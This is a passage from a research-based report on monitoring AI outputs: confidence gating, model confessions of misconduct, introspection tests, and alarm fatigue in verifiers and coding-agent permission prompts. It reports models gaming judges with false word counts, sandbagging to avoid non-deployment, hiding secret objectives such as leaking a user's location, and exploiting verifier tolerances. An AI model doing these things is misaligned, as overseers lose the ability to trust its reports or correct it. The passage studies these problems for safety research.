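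This gives a false alarm a cost beyond a reviewer's time. Suppose a separate monitor inserts the doubt, that doing so raises the success rate by G after a wrong step, and that it lowers the rate by L after a correct one. The monitor improves results only if the share of its flags that mark real errors is above

L / (G + L).

For Llama without the extra instruction, G was 10.2 points and L was 13.0, so more than 56% of the flags would have to be right. Across the four models and both kinds of instruction, the required share ranged from 20.5% to 81.4%.

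### Recalibrating the figures

The simplest way to correct a model's stated confidence is to recalibrate it. The operator collects answers with known outcomes, measures how often the model is right at each confidence level it states, and uses that rate instead. If the model is right 80% of the time when it states 95% confidence, the software treats a stated 95% as 80%.

Shen proves that recalibration can't improve the ranking of answers if it always turns a higher figure into a higher figure. The answers stay in the same order, so any threshold applied after recalibration selects a set that some threshold would have selected before it. In the earlier example, recalibration turns model A into model B, and the gate goes from releasing everything to escalating everything.

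Although recalibration cut Gemma 3 1B's calibration error on science questions from 0.687 to 0.030 in Shen's tests, the AUROC was only 0.516. The recalibrated confidence scores were correctly low overall, because the model was usually wrong, but they did not help identify the quarter of its answers that were right.

Recalibration does make a threshold easier to interpret, and known outcomes can also show whether a gate is safe enough. Shen measures two quantities at a threshold τ:

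- coverage(τ) = released answers / all answers;
- risk(τ) = wrong released answers / released answers.

A low risk in a small sample could be luck, so he calculates an upper limit on the true risk that holds with 95% confidence. With 200 test questions per task and a maximum risk of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and task could answer any questions without a person. The gate released 43.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers on misconceptions, and 14.2% of those were wrong. With a maximum risk of 10%, no combination qualified.

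Stricter limits need much more data. Even if an operator fixes the threshold in advance and sees no errors, they need 299 released answers to establish with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%. Trying several thresholds and choosing the best raises that number.

The result also applies only to questions like those in the test. Shen took thresholds that kept risk within 20% on science questions and applied them to questions about misconceptions. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The thresholds that Du and colleagues set in English had a similar problem in Tamil.

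### Getting a better signal

To improve the ranking, the operator needs information beyond the model's stated confidence. One source is repeated sampling, or asking the same question several times and checking how often the answers agree. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) combined agreement with stated confidence for three reasoning models on 17 tasks. Two samples raised the AUROC by up to 12 points on average, and further samples added little. The gains were larger in mathematics than in other sciences or the humanities.

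Meyer and colleagues found no reliable gain from averaging the two signals, but the models' stated confidence was already very informative, and there were too few errors to rule out a modest improvement. They did find that taking more samples doesn't help when a model keeps making the same mistake. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight, all three further attempts gave the same wrong answer.

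A developer with access to the model's internal activity can use the accuracy signal directly, but a customer who sees only the text can't. Miao and Ungar used their readout to estimate the right confidence for each question, then adjusted the model's activity until its stated confidence roughly matched that estimate. On maths problems, this *steering* reduced the calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The method used 50 samples per question. A developer building a gate could skip the steering and compare the readout's estimate with the threshold, since the software doesn't need a stated confidence.

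*Pinocchio* (2026) offers such customers an alternative, a separate calibrator that estimates whether another model's answer is right. In many cases where a model stated 100% confidence, the calibrator put the probability that the answer was right below 1%, and all of those answers were wrong. The researchers also simulated a gate on an agent's irreversible actions. If 90% of the released actions had to be right, the gate could release 27% to 35% of all the actions. Out of 1,000 actions, people would have to check at least 650, and about 30 wrong ones would still go ahead.

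### Training a model to state better figures

Training can improve the figures that the model itself states. Wang and colleagues examined a method that adds a Brier penalty to the usual reward for a right answer:

reward = y − (c − y)².

A right answer given with 95% confidence scores 0.9975. A wrong answer scores −0.9025 at 95% confidence but only −0.04 at 20%, so the model scores higher by reporting low confidence in answers that are likely to be wrong.

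Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already does, which was also the difficulty in the watermark training. Wang and colleagues show that the push towards or away from a confidence figure is proportional to how often the model states it, so a model that almost never states 20% gets almost no practice in doing so. After training with this reward, Qwen3-8B still used only a few figures, all of them high. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

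Their remedy, CalibSFT, first teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question. Each answer's target confidence is the average of the share of the 50 that were right and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. They then choose training examples so that every target appears equally often. The model learns its confidence from all the answers, but learns its reasoning only from the right ones. It is then trained by reinforcement learning with the Brier penalty.

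| Qwen3-8B | Maths: accuracy | Maths: AUROC | Maths: calibration error | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: AUROC | Other tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Reward for right answers only | 64.2% | 0.732 | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
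| CalibSFT, then Brier penalty | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 |

Unlike recalibration, this training improved both calibration and ranking, and accuracy didn't suffer. Rewarding right answers alone did little for either.

Whether such training works can depend on the choice of examples. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports training Gemma 3 4B on confidence targets based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. In the first attempt, Cacioli left out questions that the model usually got wrong, so that it wouldn't learn wrong answers. Almost all the remaining targets were high, and the AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

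Cacioli then included the difficult questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. The model now stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% on nearly every answer. A gate at 90% would have released about half of the answers, of which 23% were wrong. Before training, it would have released almost all of them, with 43% wrong. But the model's accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, and the answers it gave 95% confidence were correct only 77% of the time. Cacioli had not planned the second attempt in advance and describes it as exploratory.

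CalibSFT avoided that loss of accuracy, but the model's stated confidence was still less reliable outside maths, the subject of its training data. On the other tasks, the calibration error fell to 18 percentage points, about twice the error in maths. An operator who buys a model with this training would still need a set of its answers from their own task, already marked right or wrong, before choosing a threshold.

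## Can a model report its own misconduct accurately?

A confidence figure only estimates how likely an answer is to be right. An operator may also want to know whether the model ignored an instruction, cheated on a test or pursued a goal that nobody gave it. One way to find out is to ask the model for a *confession*, a separate report on whether and how it broke its instructions.

A model that has cheated may also lie about it, so most research on confessions aims to make models more honest. But even an honest model can't confess accurately if it can't identify what it did.

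### A separate reward for honesty

Reinforcement learning often relies on a judge model to score answers. If fooling the judge is easier than doing the task, the model can learn to write answers that only look good. The method that Barak and colleagues describe leaves that problem in place and adds a second output:

1. The model answers the request, and a judge scores the answer as usual.
2. The researchers ask for a confession. The model lists the objectives that a good answer should have met, says whether its answer met each one, and reports any uncertainties or conflicts.
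3. A judge scores the confession for honesty alone. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

A model that cheated keeps any reward it earned by cheating and can earn a second reward by admitting it. Barak and colleagues expect honesty to be the easiest way to earn the second reward, even from a judge that makes mistakes. Suppose a genuine attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. A model that maximises its reward will use the trick. When it writes its confession, a denial might again fool the judge half the time, but the model can support an admission by pointing to the trick in its code. If the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average than denying it.

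The judge can score a confession without an answer key, so developers can add confessions to all their ordinary training, not just to tasks designed to elicit misbehavior.

### When the model isn't sure

The example assumes that the model knows it cheated. If it is unsure, the better-paid report depends on how likely it thinks a violation is and on the mistakes the judge makes. Let m be the probability, in the model's own estimate, that it broke the rule. The judge accepts a true admission with probability a₁ and a false one with probability a₀. It accepts a false denial with probability d₁ and a true one with probability d₀. Admitting pays better when

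m(a₁ − d₁) > (1 − m)(d₀ − a₀).

The table applies this to two judges with invented error rates. They differ only in how readily they believe a false admission.

| Chance that the judge accepts | Strict judge | Credulous judge |
|---|---|---|
| a true admission (a₁) | 90% | 90% |
| a false denial (d₁) | 50% | 50% |
| a true denial (d₀) | 90% | 90% |
| a false admission (a₀) | 20% | 80% |
| **Admitting pays better if m is above** | **64%** | **20%** |

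With the strict judge, a model that is 60% sure it broke the rule gets a higher expected reward for denying it. With the credulous judge, confessing gets the higher expected reward even when the model is only 30% sure. Training could therefore produce missed violations under the strict judge and false confessions under the credulous one, even in a model that isn't deceptive. The calculation leaves out a third option, reporting the uncertainty.

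When the model is certain that it cheated, m is 1 and the original argument holds for both judges. This fits the finding mentioned earlier that models fail to confess more often after breaking a rule through confusion than after breaking it on purpose. Barak and colleagues add that the more blatant and deliberate the misconduct, the easier it should be for the model to supply convincing evidence. This is more encouraging for operators who worry mainly about deliberate cheating than for those who worry about honest mistakes.

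### The word-count experiment

Barak and colleagues tested their argument in the training that produced the chef's letter, where false word counts helped fool the judge. The judge, a weaker OpenAI model, scored both the answers and the confessions. As the model learned to exploit the judge, the judge became worse at detecting answers that broke the word limits.

The confessions improved over the same period, although the same weak judge scored them. By the end, they correctly reported nearly 100% of the answers that broke the limits. They were also mostly right about answers that met the limits, and were right about those more often than the judge was.

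A judge that can't reliably count the words in every sentence of a letter may still be able to check one sentence that a confession points out. The confession for the chef's letter, for example, said that the letter had described the new sport as requested but had failed to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words. It mentioned the word-count labels and concluded that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words. In OpenAI's published translation, the first three sentences are labelled 12, 18 and 12, but they have 11, 19 and 20 words.

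The model also didn't need to count well, because it only had to recognise that at least one sentence had the wrong length. A model that gets each sentence right 60% of the time will break the limits somewhere in 99% of its ten-sentence letters, so it could confess every time without counting and almost always be correct. The results for answers that met the limits show that the model didn't confess every time, but it may have relied partly on how difficult the request looked. The experiment also didn't include the same training without the confession reward, so it can't show how much of the improvement that reward caused.

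### More honest or more thorough

Barak and colleagues also compared a model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training, using tests unlike the training tasks. When the model hadn't misbehaved, training made little difference because its reports were already mostly correct. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report the misconduct as a failure to meet an objective and less likely to say it was unsure.

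A model that says it is unsure may be telling the truth. The tests were meant to provoke misconduct in the answers and gave the model no particular reason to lie in its confessions. The training may therefore have made the model more thorough, or more willing to commit to a verdict, without making it more honest. That would still help by narrowing the capability gap, but it wouldn't tell an operator whether a model with a reason to hide its misconduct would confess. To find that out, researchers need a setting in which the model lies before this training.

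On one test, confessions seemed to get worse after training. The model had been told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to underperform. Once trained, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers without saying that it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these confessions as borderline cases. The confessions also show that a model can report what it did but leave out why, and the reason may be what the operator most needs to know.

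### Training a model to admit its errors

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) set up a situation in which the untrained model did lie. The researchers used each of 385 school-level questions twice, once with a right answer and once with a false one, to make 770 short conversations. In each conversation, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to produce both the answers and the honest replies, so it learned to make errors and then admit them.

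They then gave the model four longer tasks. In each, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) contained a hidden objective and an instruction to keep it secret. In one task, the model had to book travel for a group of visitors using only American Airlines, even though its flights were far more expensive. In another, it planned a day trip while sending the user's location to an outside email address.

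When asked directly whether it had hidden objectives, the untrained model always denied it. The trained model scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the share of hidden objectives admitted with the share of admissions that are true. It falsely admitted to a hidden objective in 0% to 1% of cases. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none.

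Most admissions could still be false if hidden objectives are rare. If one agent in 1,000 had a hidden objective, and questioning got every such agent to admit it but also drew false admissions from 1% of the others, only about 9% of the admissions would be true.

The method also required little self-knowledge, because the prompt stated the hidden objective and the model only had to repeat it. The model achieved that objective in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, but the test counted an admission as correct even when the model had failed. The results are therefore strong evidence about whether a model will disclose an instruction, but weak evidence about whether it can report its own conduct. Li and colleagues point out that a model may pursue a goal it acquired through training without being able to describe it.

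Two further experiments show what the training examples need to contain. In the first, the researchers supplied the false answers and trained the model only to admit them. Most of the benefit disappeared, and the model no longer revealed any details of its hidden objectives. The examples probably taught GPT-4.1 little because it already admitted such errors almost every time. Training seems to make a model more honest only if the examples correct dishonesty the model would otherwise have shown.

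In the second, they used difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong, usually with the same false answer. When they trained it to call that answer false, which was correct but contradicted what the model believed, most of the benefit again disappeared. Much of it returned when they trained the model to call the answer true, in line with its belief. This is a problem for a developer who wants to use an answer key to train honest reports, because if the model can't recognise its errors, rewarding it for admitting them may teach it to say things it doesn't believe.

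As a side effect, the original training reduced how often the model followed the operator's instructions when they conflicted with the user's, from 72% to 61%. The operator had told the model to keep the objective secret, so some of the confessions may reflect weaker obedience to the operator. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause.

Other researchers have trained agents to report misconduct as it happens. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) taught GPT-4.1 to call a reporting tool when it covertly misbehaved. This cut the rate of successful attacks that went undetected from 56% to 6%.

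### Confessing to things it didn't do

A model can also confess to faults it doesn't have. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute asked ordinary models about hidden goals and behaviours that nobody had trained them to have. The table shows how often the models wrongly said yes.

| Subject of the questions | Model | False confessions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goals and exploiting rewards | Llama 3.3 70B | 4 of 22 |
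| Deliberate underperformance | Llama 3.1 8B | 6 of 11 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 11 |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 0 of 11 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 0 of 11 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 0 of 11 |
| Four specific behaviours, such as inventing citations | Llama 3.3 70B | 31 of 160 |
| | Qwen3.5 27B | 1 of 160 |
| | Qwen3.6 27B | 4 of 160 |

On the third set, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about each behaviour, and the Qwen models on 0% to 2.5%.

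Some of the answers contradict each other. Llama 3.3 70B answered that it had a "hidden objective" but not a "secret objective". Llama 3.1 8B gave four answers, of which at most one can be true: that it underperformed only on one programming benchmark, only on a type of hacking exercise, only on a set of maths problems, and on all tasks. An operator who had asked it only one of the questions would have seen a clear confession. The answers seem to depend more on the wording of each question than on any fact about the model.

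Asking more questions can expose such contradictions, but it also gives an innocent model more chances to confess falsely. If a model falsely confesses in 20% of its answers and the answers are independent, it has a 67% chance of confessing at least once in five questions. With a false confession rate of 2.5%, the chance is 12%.

Capability can't fully explain why some models make more false confessions than others. Gemma 3 27B made none about underperformance, though it scores 10 on an index of general capability cited by Cooney and colleagues and Llama 3.3 70B scores 14. Other comparisons do suggest that more capable models make fewer false confessions, since Llama 3.1 8B did worse than the larger Llama 3.3 70B, and the Qwen models are much stronger than either. But these models also come from different families and had different training. How a developer trained a model to talk about itself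 may matter as much as capability.

The researchers also questioned a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been trained to exploit the preferences of reward models (the judges used in reinforcement learning) and to hide this objective. It correctly answered three of the 11 listed questions whose true answers would have revealed the objective. It denied having been trained to exploit those preferences, but falsely confessed to a secret objective to take over the world. The denials could be lies, since it had been trained to hide its real objective, but that can't explain the false confession.

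Researchers test detection methods on *model organisms*, which are models deliberately given a known fault. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If a model has learned to act in a certain way without knowing that it does, its denial is a sincere mistake, and a test that counts the denial as a lie does not measure dishonesty.

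### Invented behaviours

Methods designed to draw out hidden behaviours can also cause false confessions. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) compared two methods that use an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. The existing method trains one adapter on many model organisms and then applies it to new models. Their own method, SAR, trains a separate adapter for each model, using that model's training data.

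They tested both on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each version 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five replies described the right behaviour.

| | Existing adapter | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one correct reply | 39% | 66% |
| Replies that described an invented behaviour | 59% | 29% |

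The existing adapter's results varied widely. For a model that slipped French phrases into its English replies, it gave a correct description on every question. For a model that switched entirely to French in response to a certain code word, the adapter never gave a correct description, and at least 99% of its replies confidently described some other behaviour. An auditor who didn't already know the answer would have had no obvious way to tell the correct descriptions from the wrong ones.

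SAR invented fewer behaviours, but inventions still accounted for most of its wrong replies. This may be partly because these methods push a model to find something to report. SAR's training includes replies that begin with "Yes" and then mention something a user might find unusual.

SAR's correct reports seem to reflect what a model has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved copies of the French-switching model at five points during its training. SAR found the behaviour on at most 8% of questions before the model had properly learned to switch languages, and on more than 50% afterwards. If SAR had only been summarising the training data, it should have found the behaviour from the start.

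Questions alone can also lead a model to report goals it doesn't have. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained student models on the outputs of teachers with hidden quirks to test whether the students would confess to them. As a control, they trained a student on the outputs of a teacher with no quirk. With the most direct prompt, this student confessed to 12 of the 14 quirks at most 1.5% of the time, but it confessed to each of the other two, forming emotional bonds with users and promoting itself, up to 16.5% of the time.

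The prompt caused much of this. Before any training, the student confessed to these two quirks 9% and 6.5% of the time. When pressed to name a goal, it often made one up about keeping users engaged or promoting its fictional developer. Students whose teachers did have these quirks confessed up to 100% and 97% of the time. A confession to either quirk would therefore multiply the odds that the quirk was real by about six. That is useful evidence but far from proof. Without the control, the researchers couldn't have known how much weight to give a confession.

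### Does a model know more about itself than an observer does?

If a model bases its confession only on the record of what it did, another model with no misconduct to hide could write the report from the same record. The reason to ask the model itself is that it might have *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an observer with the same record lacks. Researchers disagree about whether models have it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results so far "mixed".

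In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has privileged access to facts about its own behaviour. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour, then trained a second to predict the first model's behaviour from the same number of examples. The models had to predict, for instance, whether the first model would continue a number sequence with an even number, or what the second character of its reply would be. Llama 3.1 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate at predicting its own behaviour than GPT-4o was at predicting Llama's, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model.

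This kind of advantage doesn't guarantee accurate reports. Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%, but it was still wrong about half the time. The models also struggled to predict longer outputs, such as a story, and an agent's misconduct may be spread over a long series of actions.

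A model's advantage in predicting itself might not come from introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models with different training data may differ in ways that make each better at predicting itself. It also compared models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities they gave those sentences. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

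A model's report about itself sometimes looks like introspection but rests on evidence that any outside reader could use. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that correctly identified its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Later work found that the model was using surface features of the text.

### Planting a thought

Researchers can rule out clues in the text by changing a model's internal activity directly and asking whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the pattern of activity that accompanies a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity while it was considering a question. At the most effective layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. They reported the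 concept before it had influenced their output, so they couldn't have inferred it from what they had written.

Lindsey calls this ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models may invent other details of what they report. In one example, Claude correctly connected the planted pattern with loudness or shouting but also called the pattern "overly intense", a description nobody could verify.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on confessions, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked Claude about it. Claude said the word was an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in Claude's internal activity before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its account of what it had meant to say therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, as a useful confession should. But the experiment also led Claude to claim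 responsibility for a word that Lindsey had chosen.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suggest that models in such experiments may notice only that something is unusual. They added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its internal activity wasn't altered. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could often detect planted thoughts, but they also reported them in this condition. When the models had to choose between a manipulated prompt, a planted thought and no intervention, they couldn't reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from a planted thought. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) likewise argues that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content.

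Even a model's general sense that something is wrong would be useful to an operator as an alarm, but much less useful as an account of misconduct, because an account has to describe what happened.

A newer experiment shows that a successful report can be simple. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, altered its internal activity during one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's activity. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, the same as guessing. By the end of the model's training, the classifier reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

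The model had therefore learned to report information that had long been easy to find in its activity. Its accuracy also depended on where the researchers made the change, falling from 89.6% to 37.7% when they altered a slightly later layer. Even in an untrained network, the classifier found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can pass this test without any general ability to inspect its own computation. A model that can say which sentence someone altered may still be unable to say why it chose an answer.

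Models often fail to report such reasons. The same survey describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. Barak and colleagues tried confessions on tests of this kind, where a second model judged whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, the second model did worse when given the confession than when given the first model's reasoning. A confession may also leave out problems that the operator didn't think to ask about.

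### A reviewer inside the model

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of whether a model has privileged access to its own misconduct in *Split Personality Training*. They used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit a reward model's made-up preferences and to deny doing so. They added an adapter that switches on only after the model has answered, then reviews the answer. Because the adapter is off while the model writes, training the adapter to be honest can't affect the answers.

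The table compares this reviewer with the same model without the adapter and with an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B that read the same answers.

| Reviewer | Exploits detected | Clean answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The model without the adapter | 0% | 0% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| The model with the adapter | 96.6% | 4.7% |

The reviewer could often name the preference that an answer had exploited. The preferences were made up, so the ordinary model could not have known about them. Dietz and colleagues see this as evidence that the reviewer uses knowledge an outsider lacks.

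But the reviewer may have succeeded because the preferences were stored in its own weights, rather than because it had access to the model's internal activity from when the answer was written. The reviewer had also been trained to review answers, while the ordinary model had not. Another version of the method gave the reviewer the model's original internal activity, unaltered by the adapter. If access to that activity were the main advantage, this version should have done at least as well, but its overall accuracy was 85% to 87%, compared with 96%.

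Barak and colleagues suggest comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's transcripts. This test would help to separate these explanations. If both sets of confessions were equally accurate, an operator would lose little by giving the transcript to an independent model instead.

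## Why do thresholds get loosened, and what does that cost?

Word counts, critiques, confidence figures and confessions all contain honest mistakes, so an operator who treats every discrepancy as a violation will mostly get false alarms. Operators usually respond by allowing some discrepancies. In the twenty-sentence check, they set a *tolerance*, the number of wrong counts the verifier accepts without raising an alarm. The strict check has a tolerance of 0.

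### How many mistakes to accept

If errors are independent, the number of wrong counts in an honest reply follows the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k wrong counts out of twenty is

P(k) = C(20, k) × (1 − p)^k × p^(20 − k),

where p is the model's reporting accuracy and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k counts are wrong. A verifier with tolerance t raises a false alarm when k is greater than t, so its false-alarm rate is

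β = 1 − [P(0) + P(1) + … + P(t)].

| Tolerance | β at p = 0.90 | β at p = 0.98 | β at p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 33.2% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 60.8% | 6.0% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 32.3% | 0.7% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 0.06% | below 0.0001% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 0.004% | below 0.0001% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.0002% | below 0.0001% |

To keep false alarms near 1%, the operator has to accept up to five wrong counts from a 90% accurate model and up to two from a 98% accurate model. If the model is 99.9% accurate, accepting one wrong count results in about one false alarm per 5,300 honest replies. Real errors tend to come in runs, so the operator will probably see more replies with many errors than the formula predicts, and may raise the tolerance further.

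The verifier can't distinguish honest miscounts from deliberate ones. With a tolerance of 5, a model can misreport up to five counts without raising an alarm, provided it makes few honest mistakes elsewhere. Someone tampering with the text can likewise add a word to several sentences undetected.

### When the model improves and the tolerance stays

Suppose the operator tolerates up to 5 wrong counts out of 20 from a model with 90% accuracy, then switches to a model with 99.9% accuracy without changing the tolerance. A model that deliberately misreports five counts passes only if it gets the other fifteen right. The probability of that is 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, for the old model and 0.999¹⁵, or 98.5%, for the new one. The old model's honest mistakes would usually have pushed it over the limit, but the new model makes so few that it can use the whole tolerance for lies.

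If the operator cut the tolerance to 1, the verifier would catch all replies with five false counts. The model could still misreport one count and pass 98% of the time. A tolerance of 0 would stop that too, but it would also wrongly flag 2% of honest replies.

Loosening a threshold therefore does no lasting harm if the operator tightens it again once the model improves, but little will prompt them to do so. Users complain when a check is too strict, but a check that is too loose raises few alarms and so draws few complaints. With the inherited tolerance of 5, the new model would almost never set off a false alarm, and an operator could easily mistake the lack of alarms for good behaviour.

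### What people do when most alarms are false

A threshold can also be loosened in effect, without anyone changing a setting, if the people who receive the alarms stop acting on them. Designers of safety equipment usually set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation, to miss as few critical events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach. It describes a side effect, the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people who have seen many false alarms respond more slowly or less often.

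How often people respond to alarms can depend on what share of the alarms are real. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their subjects matched their response rate to the probability that an alarm was true. The rest responded to either all of the alarms or none of them.

If reviewers of the strict word-count check behaved like that majority, the check would almost stop working. With a model that is 98% accurate and one violation per 1,000 replies, only 95 of 33,301 alarms were real. A reviewer who matched the share of alarms opened to the share that were real would open about 95 and, choosing at random, would probably find no violations.

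The same problem with bedside monitors in hospitals is called *alarm fatigue*. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients in a children's hospital for 210 hours. Only 12.9% of the alarms for clinical conditions in intensive care, and 1.0% of those on a general ward, required any action. The researchers measured how long nurses took to enter the room or look in after a potentially critical alarm, and compared this with the number of alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours that had required no action.

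| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Modelled response, intensive care | Modelled response, ward | Time by which nurses had answered 75% of ward alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

Most of the slowing on the ward came from a minority of very late responses. The observed median response time was lower in the highest group (8.3 minutes) than in the lowest (9.8). The study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were, so it can't show that the earlier alarms caused the delay.

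Bonafide led a larger study at a children's hospital in 2014 and 2015. *These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 50 of the 11,745 recorded alarms were actionable and that the median response took 10.4 minutes. For alarms signalling a lethal heart rhythm, HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* gives a response time of 1.2 minutes. Response times rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to nonactionable alarms might matter more than exposure in the past few hours.

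Other studies have found a weaker effect or none. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 warnings that two aircraft might come too close, at five control facilities. Of these warnings, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false warnings were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the warning came.

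This may be because, unlike on the hospital ward, about half of the controllers' warnings were real and the controllers were following the traffic themselves. A reviewer who reads an alarm about a model's confession can seldom see what the model did as directly, and when violations are rare, far fewer than half of the alarms will be real.

Experiments with drivers also give mixed results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings in both the more reliable and the less reliable condition. The paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied at similar rates regardless of the share of false alarms. One study found a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed something.

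Ignoring alarms can also free attention for other work. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a flight-control task while they watched for conflicting traffic. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less with the alerts but did better at the flight-control task.

A whole organisation can also get used to warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in her study of the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but those flights ended safely, so managers and engineers came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. An operator could likewise accept two wrong word counts, see nothing bad follow, and then accept five.

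### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents provide the best-documented AI example of people facing too many alarms. By default, Claude Code used to ask users for permission before running a command that might do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they looked at plans more closely than at individual commands.

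Anthropic then tested how well people review such prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. An automatic classifier called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier missed only six of the commands that testers rejected, so adding human review would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

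Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains the decline, but it can't explain why they missed about 83% near the start. They may already have been in the habit of clicking "approve", or they may have cared less because the code wasn't their own. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default.

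Many users had loosened the check themselves. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. This looks like the normalisation of deviance, though some users may have had good reason to trust the agent more as it improved.

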